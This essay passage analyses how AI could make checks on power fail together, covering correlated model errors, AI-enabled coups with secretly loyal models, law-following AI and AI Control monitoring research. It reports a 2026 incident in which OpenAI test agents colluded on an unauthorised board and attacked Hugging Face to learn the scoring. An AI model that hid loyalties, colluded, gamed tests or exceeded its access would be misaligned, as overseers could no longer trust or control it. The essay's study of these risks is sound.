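After the third check, adding more makes almost no difference. Cutting β from 10% to 1% would make total failure about ten times rarer.

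A β of 10% is high for machinery but plausible. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of Norwegian lecture slides by Rausand and Lundteigen, gives a range of 1% to 10% for sensors under an international safety standard. It also distinguishes the root cause of a failure from the "coupling factor" that exposes several parts to that cause. On the DC-10, the root cause was the broken engine and the coupling factor was the position of the pipes. For checks on power, a coupling factor could be a shared supplier, a shared source of money or, as in Germany, a shared legal protection.

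The model overstates the danger in one respect, because it assumes that the shared cause always disables every check. A shared cause may only weaken a check, as when a newspaper loses half its reporters but can still publish.

### Independent programmers, similar mistakes

Engineers can move pipes apart, but it is harder to keep people from making the same mistakes. In *N-version programming*, several programmers write their own versions of a program without consulting one another, and the computer uses the result that most versions produce. This works well only if the programmers make different mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported the best-known test of whether they do.

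In one experiment, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Every program was then run on the same million random test cases. Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. If the programs had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. In fact this happened on 1,255 tests, and on two of these, eight programs failed at once.

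Some of the shared mistakes came from gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees, not just when it is zero. In the first analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities, so working at different universities had not made the students think differently. The students also tended to name the same parts of the task as the hardest.

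Supporters of the method criticized the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of describing it inaccurately. The experiment did have limits, since it used a single small problem and most of the students had little professional experience. It also didn't show that extra versions are useless, because no more than eight programs failed on the same test, so a majority vote of all 27 would have been right every time.

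### AI models, similar mistakes

Language models have made it cheap to produce extra versions of a program, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have started to experiment with them. Cheap second opinions from different models could also help regulators, journalists and courts, if the models make different mistakes.

Different AI models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' wrong answers on two large sets of multiple-choice questions. On one set, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. On the other set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. A regulator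 that switches to a more accurate model may therefore share more of its mistakes with everyone else.

Having models vote may not help much. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, which was worse than the best single model's 90.5%.

A standard formula converts the correlation between judges' errors, ρ, into the number of independent judges that *n* of them are worth:

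n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between models from different families. At those correlations, ten copies of one model are worth about 1.4 independent judges, and ten models from different families are worth about 2.2. Even a million models with a correlation of 0.40 would be worth no more than 2.5.

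Such figures may exaggerate how alike the models are. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, point out that even independent models tend to fail on the same questions if some questions are harder than others. When they allowed for difficulty, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and in some cases agreement fell slightly below the expected level. But they had to judge a question's difficulty by how many models got it wrong. When they looked only at OpenAI's models, which presumably have a lot in common, the method found almost no correlation, because it treated shared mistakes as a sign of hard questions. The correlation appeared as they added other companies' models. Errors in a test can also look like shared mistakes by the models. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found flawed questions on which nearly all of 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer.

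The results also vary with the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini in forecasting 568 events. The errors of any three forecasters would be fairly correlated, because a surprising event makes them all wrong in the same direction. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared models on 62 tasks and found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, although the average correlation within a group of other models was 0.90.

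For someone who depends on several AI-assisted checks, the reason the models agree matters less than the fact that they agree. If a fraud is too subtle for every available model, the tax office, the auditor and the newspaper may all miss it. The reason matters more when choosing a remedy, because adding a second supplier helps with one company's blind spot but not with a problem that is too hard for every company's models.

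### What checks on power might share

AI could also weaken separate checks at the same time even if they don't rely on similar models. Strikes, tax revolts and officials' refusals all work because power-holders need people's cooperation, so they would all weaken if AI removed that need. Kulveit and colleagues add that this could begin before AI can do the work. Companies that expect AI to take over a task have less reason to train people for it, and students who expect the same have less reason to learn it, so fewer people will have skills worth withholding.

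Regulators, courts, unions and newspapers could also come to rely on the same two or three AI vendors. They could then share a blind spot, lose service at the same time, or receive the same unannounced change to a model. The vendor may also be the company they are scrutinizing. A union that used ChatGPT to prepare for negotiations with OpenAI would depend on the employer for advice.

AI can also speed up decisions much more than it speeds up review. If an agency makes 1,000 decisions a day and a court can review ten, it reviews 1% of them. If AI raises the agency's output to 100,000 decisions a day and the court still reviews ten, that share falls to 0.01%. Courts can use AI too, but hearings, appeals and votes are slow partly because people need time to prepare and argue.

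*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how review could also lose its staff. AI systems competing for attention amplify one visible crisis after another, and governments move analysts from long-term problems to emergencies until nobody is left who can do the long-term work. In the paper's simulation, human institutions lose the capacity to recover within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with some common safeguards. Those figures come from the simulation's assumptions, not data, so they can't be used to predict when this might happen.

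Finally, voters, journalists and protesters need to know roughly what is going on. Kulveit and colleagues think societies slowly learn to resist new forms of manipulation, as they did with spam, but that AI could produce new forms faster than people learn to resist them. They also note that companies with large investments in frontier AI own most of the biggest social media sites.

| Shared cause | Checks it weakens most | Checks that may survive it |
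|---|---|---|
| Power-holders stop needing people | Strikes, officials' refusals, threats to move away | Courts, elections |
| Everyone uses the same few models | Regulators, auditors and journalists who rely on AI | Strikes, groups that meet in person |
| Decisions outpace review | Courts, legislatures, competition authorities | Permits that a project needs before it can start |
| Public information degrades | Elections, the press, protest | Large customers with their own data |

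None of these causes would disable every check, so the beta-factor model would overstate the danger from any one of them. But advances in AI could bring about all four at once.

### How one failure can spread

Checks can also fail one after another, when the first failure makes the next more likely. Engineers call this a *cascading failure* and treat it separately from common-mode failure. Suppose that five checks stand in a fixed order, and that each failure adds ten percentage points to the next check's chance of failing. The chance that all of them fail is

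0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.0012

or about once in 830, without any shared cause.

Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that the economy, culture and the state would correct one another if AI made one of them less responsive to people. Two of the reasons describe something like a cascade.

One reason separate checks can fail together is that their influence on each other can work for or against human values. A government can use its power over companies to protect the public or to seize property from its critics. Companies can pay for good journalism or for misleading advertising. If AI makes the economy less responsive to people, those who profit can use their money to change laws and opinions. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of the tobacco industry, which spent decades influencing governments and public attitudes.

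But the tobacco companies eventually lost much of that fight. In 1998 they agreed to pay 46 American states more than $200 billion over 25 years. If influence between systems is neutral, it can spread repairs as well as damage, so this argument shows only that checks and balances might fail.

Separate checks can also fail together because using one system to correct another can shift the burden instead of removing it. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government taxes AI companies to give everyone an income. This would solve the immediate problem of poverty, but the government would no longer need most people's taxes and they would need its payments, so influence would shift from them to the government. Friedman's blacklisted screenwriter could look for another employer, but someone who lived on a state income would have nowhere else to apply. Similarly, a government that protected people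 from manipulative AI content would gain power over what they could read. Giving voters more direct control over the government to limit that power would make it more vulnerable to anyone who could manipulate voters.

Dependence on the state does not always make people powerless. Pensioners in many countries live largely on public money, and politicians are usually afraid to cut it because pensioners vote in large numbers and younger workers expect pensions of their own. The burden-shifting argument is therefore strongest where elections are already weak.

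The third reason is that the same incentives act on the economy, culture and the state. Companies adopt AI because their rivals do, and governments adopt it because other countries do. People turn to AI companions because they are patient and always available. People can lose influence this way without anyone intending it and without any AI system seeking power. Of the three arguments, this one is closest to describing a common-mode failure. The other two depend on it because it explains why all three systems would move in the same direction. It is also easier to test, since researchers can measure whether institutions under more competitive pressure hand over more decisions to AI.

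### Seizing power with few accomplices

People could also disable checks on purpose. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, analyses how a head of state, a military official or an AI company's chief executive could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy.

The first danger is a workforce of AI systems loyal to one leader. The Nazis needed hundreds of thousands of stormtroopers, police and officials to take control of Germany. Suppose, for illustration, that a coup needs 1,000 soldiers and each has a 1% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Copies of one AI model share nearly everything that could make them refuse, so they would tend to obey or refuse together. If one model controls 1,000 armed robots and has a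 single 1% chance of refusing, the chance that they all obey is 99%. The actual difference would be smaller, because real soldiers watch one another and often obey or refuse together, and a coup can survive some refusals.

Militaries would presumably try to build robots that obey the law, but Forethought describes how they might fail. During a confrontation with a rival, a military could rush to deploy robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without anyone deciding which should take priority. Officials may also be reluctant to let a machine decide that an order is illegal, especially in a constitutional dispute that divides lawyers.

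The second danger is a secret loyalty, which would make an AI system behave normally until its real master gave an order. A chief executive whose AI systems did most of the company's research could tell them to build this loyalty into the next generation, which would then pass it on. The military might eventually buy systems based on those models, and its tests could miss the loyalty if the company's AI were much better than the testers'. In 2025, Forethought judged that inserting a secret loyalty into a leading model unnoticed would be very difficult, because it would take a lot of technical work and existing examples of deceptive models were easy to detect.

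The third danger is that only a few people have access to the most capable systems. Developers use new models internally for months before releasing them, and they have good safety reasons to withhold a model that is expert at hacking or designing weapons. But these limits may not stop a chief executive who demands unrestricted access. If AI then speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could become a very large advantage. A small group could use it to plan a political takeover, break into military robots or secretly build its own weapons. It would not need to defeat the whole army, because some past coups succeeded with a few battalions that could stop other units from intervening.

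These dangers reinforce one another. Openly loyal AI researchers could insert secret loyalties, exclusive access would help hide them, and secretly loyal systems could give bad advice to their master's opponents.

Forethought says that all of this requires AI far beyond the systems of 2025, and that the loyalty of robots matters only once militaries and governments have widely deployed them. METR found that people still control the research at Anthropic. While people are in control, a chief executive would have to deceive many colleagues or persuade them to help, but that protection would weaken as AI took over their work. The would-be ruler would also have to trust the machines, which might have aims of their own.

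### Reasons to doubt that everything fails at once

AI is spreading unevenly. Many programmers use it constantly, while some government offices struggle to follow up the warnings their software already gives them. If checks weaken at different times, those that still work can help restore the others. How much this helps depends on how long repairs take. Suppose one check fails every two years. If each takes a year to rebuild, no more than one will be out of action at a time, but if each takes ten years, five eventually will be. American unions have been shrinking for decades, which suggests that some checks recover slowly or not at all. Uneven adoption also creates pressure to catch up, because a country that keeps people in charge of more decisions may fall behind economically and militarily compared with one that does not.

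Institutions have adapted to new technology before. In the century after factories spread, workers in many countries won the vote, the right to form unions and public pensions. But Kulveit and colleagues attribute such concessions partly to governments' need for people, and they think the same need helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies. Institutions might have to adapt to AI without that pressure. In the milder version of the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay rich while their influence shrinks, so there might also be no event as visible as a plane crash to prompt reform.

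Some failures may make others less likely, which Rausand and Lundteigen call negative dependence. Suppose two checks each normally fail 10% of the time. If they are independent, both fail once in 100 times. If the first one's failure lowers the second's chance of failing to 5%, both fail once in 200 times. Galbraith's countervailing power would work in a similar way. When Congress did not regulate AI, several states did. However, the second check needs its own resources to compensate for the first, and federal preemption could remove the states' power to respond.

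Shared weaknesses can also hamper the powerful. A government that relies on the same models as its critics will have the same blind spots, and secret police who trust a flawed model may watch the wrong people. These errors give some protection against control, but they can also lead the police to detain people wrongly.

People could ask AI systems how to keep their influence, which no earlier society could do, and this might do a lot of good if the systems were honest and capable. But advice that is good for each person can still make everyone worse off. For example, an honest adviser would tell a company to automate if its rivals were automating, and this would often be the right advice for that company.

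Nobody has measured the chance that a country's checks will fail together, and perhaps nobody can. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that experiments could not justify assuming independent failures even for programs that have to be extremely reliable. Constitutions are harder to test than programs because nobody can run one a million times. Engineers often choose β by expert judgement or with a checklist, and one checklist from 1987 allows values from about 0.1% to 30%. In the example with five checks, that range puts the chance that all five fail anywhere from 1 in 9,000 to 1 in 33.

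The calculation is therefore more useful for deciding what to look for than for making predictions. Researchers could count how many regulators, courts and newsrooms use the same vendor's models. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's share of the economy, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws. These figures could show that seemingly separate checks had begun to depend on the same things, though they would not give a value for β.

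## Checks and balances among institutions run by AI

Suppose a country avoids all of these failures. Its courts still overrule its regulators and its auditors still catch false accounts, but AI systems now do the work in all these institutions. People could lose control of this government even if every check keeps working. Institutions *restrain* one another when each can stop the others from breaking the rules, and they *represent* people when their decisions respond to what people want. Restraint and representation have usually occurred together because both depended on the same human officials.

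### A region with no breaches

In a hypothetical region, AI systems run the planning regulator, the auditor and the court. The region's charter requires all three to maximise measured output, meaning the value of everything sold there, and lets each challenge the others. The regulator must decide how to use some land by the river.

| Use of the land | Measured output per year | Worth to residents per year |
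|---|---|---|
| Park | $1 million | $12 million |
| Warehouse with a riverside path | $20 million | $5 million |
| Data centre | $25 million | $2 million |

The last column shows how much residents would pay in total for each option. The regulator approves the warehouse because it has underestimated the data centre's sales. The auditor finds the mistake, and the court orders the regulator to approve the data centre. Annual output rises by $5 million, while the land's annual value to residents falls by $3 million.

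Later the auditor counts some sales twice. The regulator objects, and the court makes the auditor correct its accounts. Then the court delays a case to hear from residents who want a park. The delay lowers output, so the auditor reports it, and the court cancels the hearing. At the end of the year the records show no outstanding breach.

Each institution has its own resources, can see the others' figures and can force a correction, but nothing makes any of them accountable to the residents. If the auditor had been less careful, the residents would at least have kept the riverside path.

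Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) applies this to AI agents that are rewarded for finishing tasks even when they skip required procedures, and proposes a test of whether agents follow those procedures under pressure. The region's institutions would pass because they follow their procedures. The fault lies in the charter, which the residents should change if they still can. Human officials might have applied it less strictly in the meantime, since a judge who walked by the river every morning would have had a reason to hear the residents out.

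### What Madison took for granted

In *Federalist No. 51*, Madison expected ambition to make officials defend their branches in a government "administered by men over men". Those officials also paid taxes, had neighbours and expected to return to private life. In *Federalist No. 57*, he argued that any law members of the House of Representatives made would also apply to "themselves and their friends", and that frequent elections would remind them whom they depended on.

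These ties served some people far better than others, and in 1788 they did nothing for most enslaved people. But even a selfish official brought some of the public's interests into government.

Engineers could train an AI court to defend its powers as firmly as a human judge would, which would reproduce the ambition Madison relied on to keep the branches of government in check. But the court would not live among the people it judges, pay taxes or face election.

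### From advice to review

A government can lose representation gradually while people remain formally in charge. AI first advises officials, then drafts their decisions. Officials start to approve the drafts by default, and eventually another AI system reviews them instead.

AI advice can help the public at first. In 2025 the British government's Consult software sorted more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures into themes, and officials checked its work. Software like this can read every response, even when officials only have time to read a sample. But if officials stop reading the responses themselves, they may never see a complaint that fits none of the themes.

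Drafting has more influence, because the first draft determines what everyone else argues about. In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates approved an office that would use AI to help write and amend laws. In July 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that an AI tool had helped the US housing department make decisions on 1,083 sections of its regulations in under two weeks. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US transportation department planned to draft rules with Google's Gemini, and that its general counsel had told staff the department wanted rules that were "good enough."

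Reviewers approve by default when they have no time to disagree. An official who must sign 400 drafts in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. ProPublica reported in 2023 that, over two months, doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims flagged by software, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. Since January 2026, private companies have used AI to review requests for certain treatments in six states for Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. Only a clinician may refuse a request, which is a real safeguard, but the companies earn a share of the money that refusals save.

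Sometimes the human review doesn't happen. In July 2025 two American federal judges withdrew orders that contained serious errors. They later told the Senate that their staff had used AI to help draft the orders, which went out before the usual checks. Lawyers in the two cases, whose clients had something to lose, had noticed the errors. If AI systems also argued the cases and reviewed the orders, a harmful error might pass through every stage without being seen by anyone who cared about it.

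These examples mostly involve advice and drafting, and officials can still overrule the software. Some governments hope to go further. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) quotes an American official who was watching Elon Musk's cost-cutting team and described its goal as "replacing the human workforce with machines".

### Critch's production web

Officials might see that they are losing influence and still carry on, because stopping alone would put them at a disadvantage. The AI researcher Andrew Critch describes this problem in his 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. A "robust agent-agnostic process" tends to reach the same result whichever people or machines carry out its steps. In his example, a group walking to a restaurant arrives no matter who is in front, and anyone who wanders off soon rejoins the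 others.

His main example is the "production web". Companies adopt software that does their managers' work, and those that refuse fall behind. The most automated companies increasingly trade with one another because they can make deals faster. Their products are so cheap that nobody can easily show in court that the companies do harm. Eventually they use up the farmland, water and even oxygen that people need to survive.

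Critch tells the story several times with different details but the same ending. Companies automate management first in one version and engineering first in another. They may abandon banks for being too slow, or the banks may automate to keep up. In the version where the banks automate, governments also demand more detailed reports, but some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, and stricter countries have to follow or lose importance.

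Replacing the invented region's regulator with a kinder one might therefore achieve little if neighbouring regions competed for the same data centres. Critch wants AI systems that care about people's survival, but he also wants to reduce the competitive pressure on those systems. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who advised him on the idea, recommends looking at the structure of the market before the conduct of any one firm. That structure includes whether there are monopolies, captured regulators or unions.

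The story's weak point is that an AI chief executive that really served its shareholders would presumably warn them before the company used up their oxygen. Critch answers that boards would already have told their systems to stop consulting them, because consultation was slow and rival boards had given it up. All the boards might regret this and still fail to agree on a change. That is plausible for small decisions, but harder to believe when everyone's survival is visibly at stake. Governments have also limited harmful competition before, for instance with laws on working hours and pollution. But those laws depended on governments having the means to enforce them, which the stricter countries in Critch's story lose.

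### AI that refuses unlawful orders

O'Keefe and colleagues think AI could work safely in government if developers built it to obey the law. A *law-following AI* serves the people in charge of it, but it refuses unlawful orders and won't use unlawful means to carry out lawful ones. They contrast it with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only to keep its boss out of trouble.

In one example, a prison warden wants to punish a disrespectful prisoner and forges a doctor's note to stop his daily medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay. If an AI warden did the same, the prisoner might get nothing, because the federal law he would sue under applies only to a "person", the medical staff were deceived, and the state itself may be immune. A law-following AI warden would not have forged the note.

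The threat of punishment is already weak against human officials, who may have immunity, employers who pay their damages or a president willing to pardon them. AI doesn't fear prison or disgrace. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that few participants at a Cambridge conference disputed that liability would deter government AI less than it deters human officials.

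O'Keefe and colleagues would bar AI agents from sensitive government jobs until someone had shown that they reliably follow the law. Courts could cancel the orders of agents that break the law, and Congress could require government agents to run on chips that accept only certified systems. The agents would have legal duties without being legal persons. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) calls this the proposal's central innovation.

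Developers could instead give AI a set of moral values, but people would argue about whose values to use. In early 2024, when users asked Google's Gemini for pictures of German soldiers from 1943, it drew racially diverse ones, and critics accused the company of imposing its employees' politics. Laws, by contrast, come from elected legislatures, and courts can settle what they mean. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that citizens can comment on proposed regulations and serve on juries, while the public has little say in how companies train their models.

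Law-following AI would thus be connected to the public through the legislature, and would preserve the representation the law already provides without adding any. AI officials would have to respect elections, hearings and a right to sue where the law required them. In the invented region, however, they would enforce the output rule.

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, supports law-following AI because it could preserve a balance of power. In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, he points out that soldiers and officials can refuse to help a would-be dictator. Law-following AI could refuse too. The similarity between copies of a model, which makes AI staff dangerous when they are loyal to such a leader, would then be an advantage.

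Davidson also proposes that AI systems from different companies inspect one another for hidden loyalties. For example, an Anthropic system could be able to shut down a military robot controlled by an OpenAI system. He wants military AI to report to many people instead of one.

Refusal may not be enough, though. A small part of an army can carry out a coup if everyone else believes it has already won. Davidson said that if 10% of AI systems were secretly loyal to the plotters and the other 90% did nothing in the confusion, the coup could succeed. To resist, the 90% would have to decide which side was breaking the law.

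### Who interprets the law

O'Keefe and colleagues admit they have not settled how an AI should make such decisions. If it relied on its own reading of the law, it might reach conclusions that no court would accept. If it predicted how a court would rule, its conclusions would stay closer to those of human judges, but many of the laws that bind a president never come before a court. When making these predictions, it would also have to ignore its own ability to bribe or frighten the judges. Davidson suggests predicting what the Supreme Court would decide if its members were acting in good faith, so that judges who joined a coup could not get the AI to join too. But the AI would then have to decide whether the judges were sincere.

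The American president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch. If AI had to accept them, a president could get around many limits by finding a compliant lawyer, but letting AI reject them would mean software overruling an elected leader. A single district judge's ruling might also change the behaviour of every government AI, so O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving such disputes to panels of judges chosen at random from around the country.

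Developers would also have to decide whether the AI should follow a law's wording or its purpose. Human officials disagree about this, and their disagreements help bring difficult cases to court. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that courts have ways to limit ambiguity, such as appeals, while training AI on written principles has nothing comparable.

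### When the law is unjust

A law-following AI would enforce unjust laws as faithfully as just ones. During the Montgomery bus boycott, prosecutors charged more than 80 of its leaders under a state law against boycotts, and in November 1956 a judge banned the boycotters' car pool. A law-following system that scheduled the cars would have had to stop. O'Keefe and colleagues focus mainly on AI in government and might exempt the protesters' software, but AI police would still have enforced segregation on the buses until a higher court ruled against it. The AI police would then have obeyed at once, whereas many southern officials resisted desegregation rulings for years.

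O'Keefe and colleagues accept that legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, noted that the United States began with an illegal break from Britain. Davidson agreed that even a careful version of law-following might fix too much in place. Once a country has automated its army, he said, the software will determine what the army does if California tries to secede, whether or not anyone has thought about it. He suggested that in a constitutional crisis AI might weigh what was best for everyone instead of following the letter of the law, which would again raise the question of whose values it should use.

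### Who can change the instructions

Whether an AI obeys the law can depend heavily on what its users tell it. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) gave agents commercial tasks in which they could choose copyrighted material. Open-weight models chose much more of it when users told them to disregard the law, while proprietary models were less affected. All the models broke the rules far less often when told to comply, though people given the same instruction broke them less often than any model. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) gave agents innocent requests and found that they still didn't follow the law reliably enough to be trusted.

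In a government, the person who can change an AI's instructions may be the one the AI is supposed to restrain. In May 2025 xAI's Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, which the company blamed on an unauthorised change to the model's instructions. One edit like this can alter every copy of a model at once, whereas a corrupt minister has to win over human officials one by one.

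Albania's prime minister appointed an AI system called Diella as "minister" for public procurement in September 2025 and promised tenders free of corruption. In December, prosecutors had the head of the agency that built it placed under house arrest in an investigation into rigged tenders. The case shows why the people responsible for an AI official also need oversight, although the accusations are not evidence that anyone tampered with Diella.

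AI could also influence the laws it has to obey. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI agents to use contracts and courts for their own tasks, and to help write, interpret and enforce the law. If legislators approved AI drafts by default, AI systems could end up writing their own restraints, and the public would have less influence over the law through the legislature.

### Do AI systems restrain one another?

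AI reviewers can be biased towards their own work. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked models to rate summaries of news articles. The models tended to score their own summaries higher than other models' summaries, even when human readers thought the summaries were equally good. Models that were better at recognising their own writing also favoured it more. Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, found that models choosing between products favoured those described by AI over those described by people, and did so more strongly than human judges.

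A model's preference for its own work can be justified if the work is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) tested this on mathematics, factual questions and programming, where answers can be checked. Stronger models were often right to prefer their own answers, but when those answers were wrong, they were especially likely to prefer them anyway. Letting models reason at length before judging reduced this problem. An AI court might therefore judge most cases well but be poor at recognising its own mistakes. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that when similar agents make the same error, their agreement can look like successful checking.

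AI-run institutions can check each other better when they use different models. In *AI Control* (2024), Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues told GPT-4 to hide flaws in programs and used the weaker GPT-3.5 to look for them, with people checking a small number of suspicious cases. The best arrangements let through far fewer flawed programs than simpler ones. This is good evidence that one AI system can restrain another when people design the arrangement and make the final checks.

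The Hugging Face incident shows that agents with a shared goal can work together even when a test is supposed to keep them apart. About 1,200 OpenAI agents were taking part in the cybersecurity test in July 2026. METR reported in August that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face. According to METR, their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test would be scored.

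Madison relied on separation as well as rivalry, and wanted each branch to get its members through channels "having no communication whatever with one another". OpenAI's agents were meant to be separate, but they cooperated because they had similar tasks and much to gain from sharing what they learned. They all came from one company and had no instructions to police one another, so their behavior is weak evidence of how a court and a regulator run by AIs from rival developers would behave. Still, about 500 agents took no part in the attack but did not prevent it. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

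## How new counterweights could form

Hugging Face could expose the July attack because it was a separate company with its own security staff. Many people would now like more outsiders to be able to check AI developers. A new counterweight also needs a group that gains from restraining the stronger side, a resource the stronger side cannot easily do without, a way to organise, and time to grow before the stronger side can stop it.

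### How American unions grew

In September 1919 about 350,000 American steelworkers went on strike. They had a reason to organise and labour to withhold, but 24 unions shared the leadership, officials in western Pennsylvania banned their meetings, and the companies hired replacements. The strike collapsed in January 1920. Union membership took a long time to grow substantially, according to figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

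| Year | Union members (millions) | Share of non-farm employees |
|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 3.4 | 11.6% |
| 1933 | 2.7 | 11.3% |
| 1935 | 3.6 | 13.2% |
| 1936 | 4.0 | 13.7% |
| 1937 | 7.0 | 22.6% |
| 1939 | 8.8 | 28.6% |
| 1945 | 14.3 | 35.5% |

The Wagner Act of July 1935 set up a board that could hold union elections and order employers to bargain. Many employers ignored the law because their lawyers expected the Supreme Court to strike it down, and union membership grew by only about 400,000 in the following year.

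The means to organise came from within the labour movement. In November 1935, John L. Lewis of the miners' union and several other union leaders formed a committee to recruit everyone in a factory into one union instead of dividing them by craft. On 30 December 1936, car workers in Flint, Michigan, sat down inside General Motors' plants and refused to leave, so the company could not bring in replacements. One plant held the dies that stamped body parts for many GM models. The company's output fell from about 50,000 cars in December to only 125 in the first week of February.

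Michigan's governor, Frank Murphy, gave the strikers time. He sent troops to keep order but didn't use them to clear the plants, although a judge had ordered the strikers out. GM recognised the union on 11 February 1937, and US Steel signed an agreement in March without a strike. The Supreme Court upheld the Wagner Act in April.

The Supreme Court and Congress soon limited what unions could do. In 1939 the Court ruled that employers could dismiss sit-down strikers, and in 1947 Congress restricted boycotts and let states ban contracts that required workers to join a union. By then unions had more than 14 million members, partly because factories had needed so many workers during the war. Earlier legal protection for unions clearly helped, but membership grew little until the sit-down strikers showed that they could halt production.

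### Assistants and computers for the public

AI threatens the resource the Flint strikers relied on, so new counterweights will need different resources. The table applies the opening section's four questions to six proposals, assuming each works as its supporters hope.

| Design | Its own resources | What it can see | Cost it can impose | Tie to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistants loyal to citizens | What users pay | The user's own affairs | Appeals, complaints and lost custom | Strong, if users control them |
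| Public computing | A government budget | Little by itself | Lost sales for private suppliers | Elections |
| Several suppliers of government AI | Each supplier's other customers | Each other's products, if allowed | A refusal the buyer can survive | Weak |
| Oversight by several branches | Public money and staff | What the law lets them demand | Laws, orders and budget cuts | Elections |
| Evaluators inside companies | Grants or company money | A great deal, if the company agrees | Bad publicity | Weak |
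| Wide ownership of AI capital | Shares and dividends | What shareholders see | Votes against managers | Strong, if the shares carry votes |

Sayash Kapoor, Noam Kolt and Seth Lazar argued for loyal assistants in "Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents" (2025). They feared that agents run by large technology companies would watch users and lock them in. An agent under the user's control could compare contracts, appeal against a refused benefit or move the user's data to a competitor.

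Millions of people already use AI assistants, but companies control nearly all of them. In early 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, while promising that they would not affect its answers. Even an assistant that serves only its user's interests needs other companies to give it access to their services. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity to stop its agent from shopping on Amazon for customers. Such exclusion is probably the most likely reason AI assistants would fail as a counterweight, because an assistant that cannot deal with the largest companies gives its user little bargaining power.

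Public computing would give universities, journalists and small companies an alternative to the big cloud providers. Narechania and Sitaraman support it, and several governments have started on a small scale. The US National Science Foundation launched a pilot in 2024 that gives researchers computing time. California has asked a group of experts to plan a public cloud called CalCompute and report by 1 January 2027. New York's Empire AI began with about $400 million. Training a single frontier model in 2026 would cost ten times that if costs followed the trend Korinek and Vipra described.

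A public computer could be useful without training frontier models, since it could run open-weight ones. The more serious weakness is that the government could deny computing time to its critics. An independent board with guaranteed funding would make this harder, but the legislature can still abolish the board.

### More suppliers and more overseers

Forethought warns that if key institutions in government and the military all rely on one AI project, that project becomes a single point of failure. Its report on coups recommends buying military AI from several suppliers and ensuring that no one person commands enough of it to seize power. In 2025, the Pentagon signed similar contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

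These contracts made the Pentagon less dependent on any one company, but they also made it easier to punish Anthropic, since the military could turn to the other three. Several suppliers restrain the government only if more than one of them would refuse the same improper request. Separate suppliers may also rely on the same AI. Forethought describes a future in which many defence contractors use the leading project's AI to design their systems, because they cannot compete otherwise. A hidden loyalty or security flaw in that AI could then spread to all of their systems, so a buyer would need to know which models designed a product as well as who sold it.

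Some proposed restraints would operate inside the AI companies. Tom Davidson said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that a company automating its research should keep people in charge of each team and separate the teams, so that nobody could tamper with the whole system. He also wants companies to publish their best analyses of what their models can do and to involve many people in writing them. But a company's leaders can reverse such rules, which is one reason to add outside overseers.

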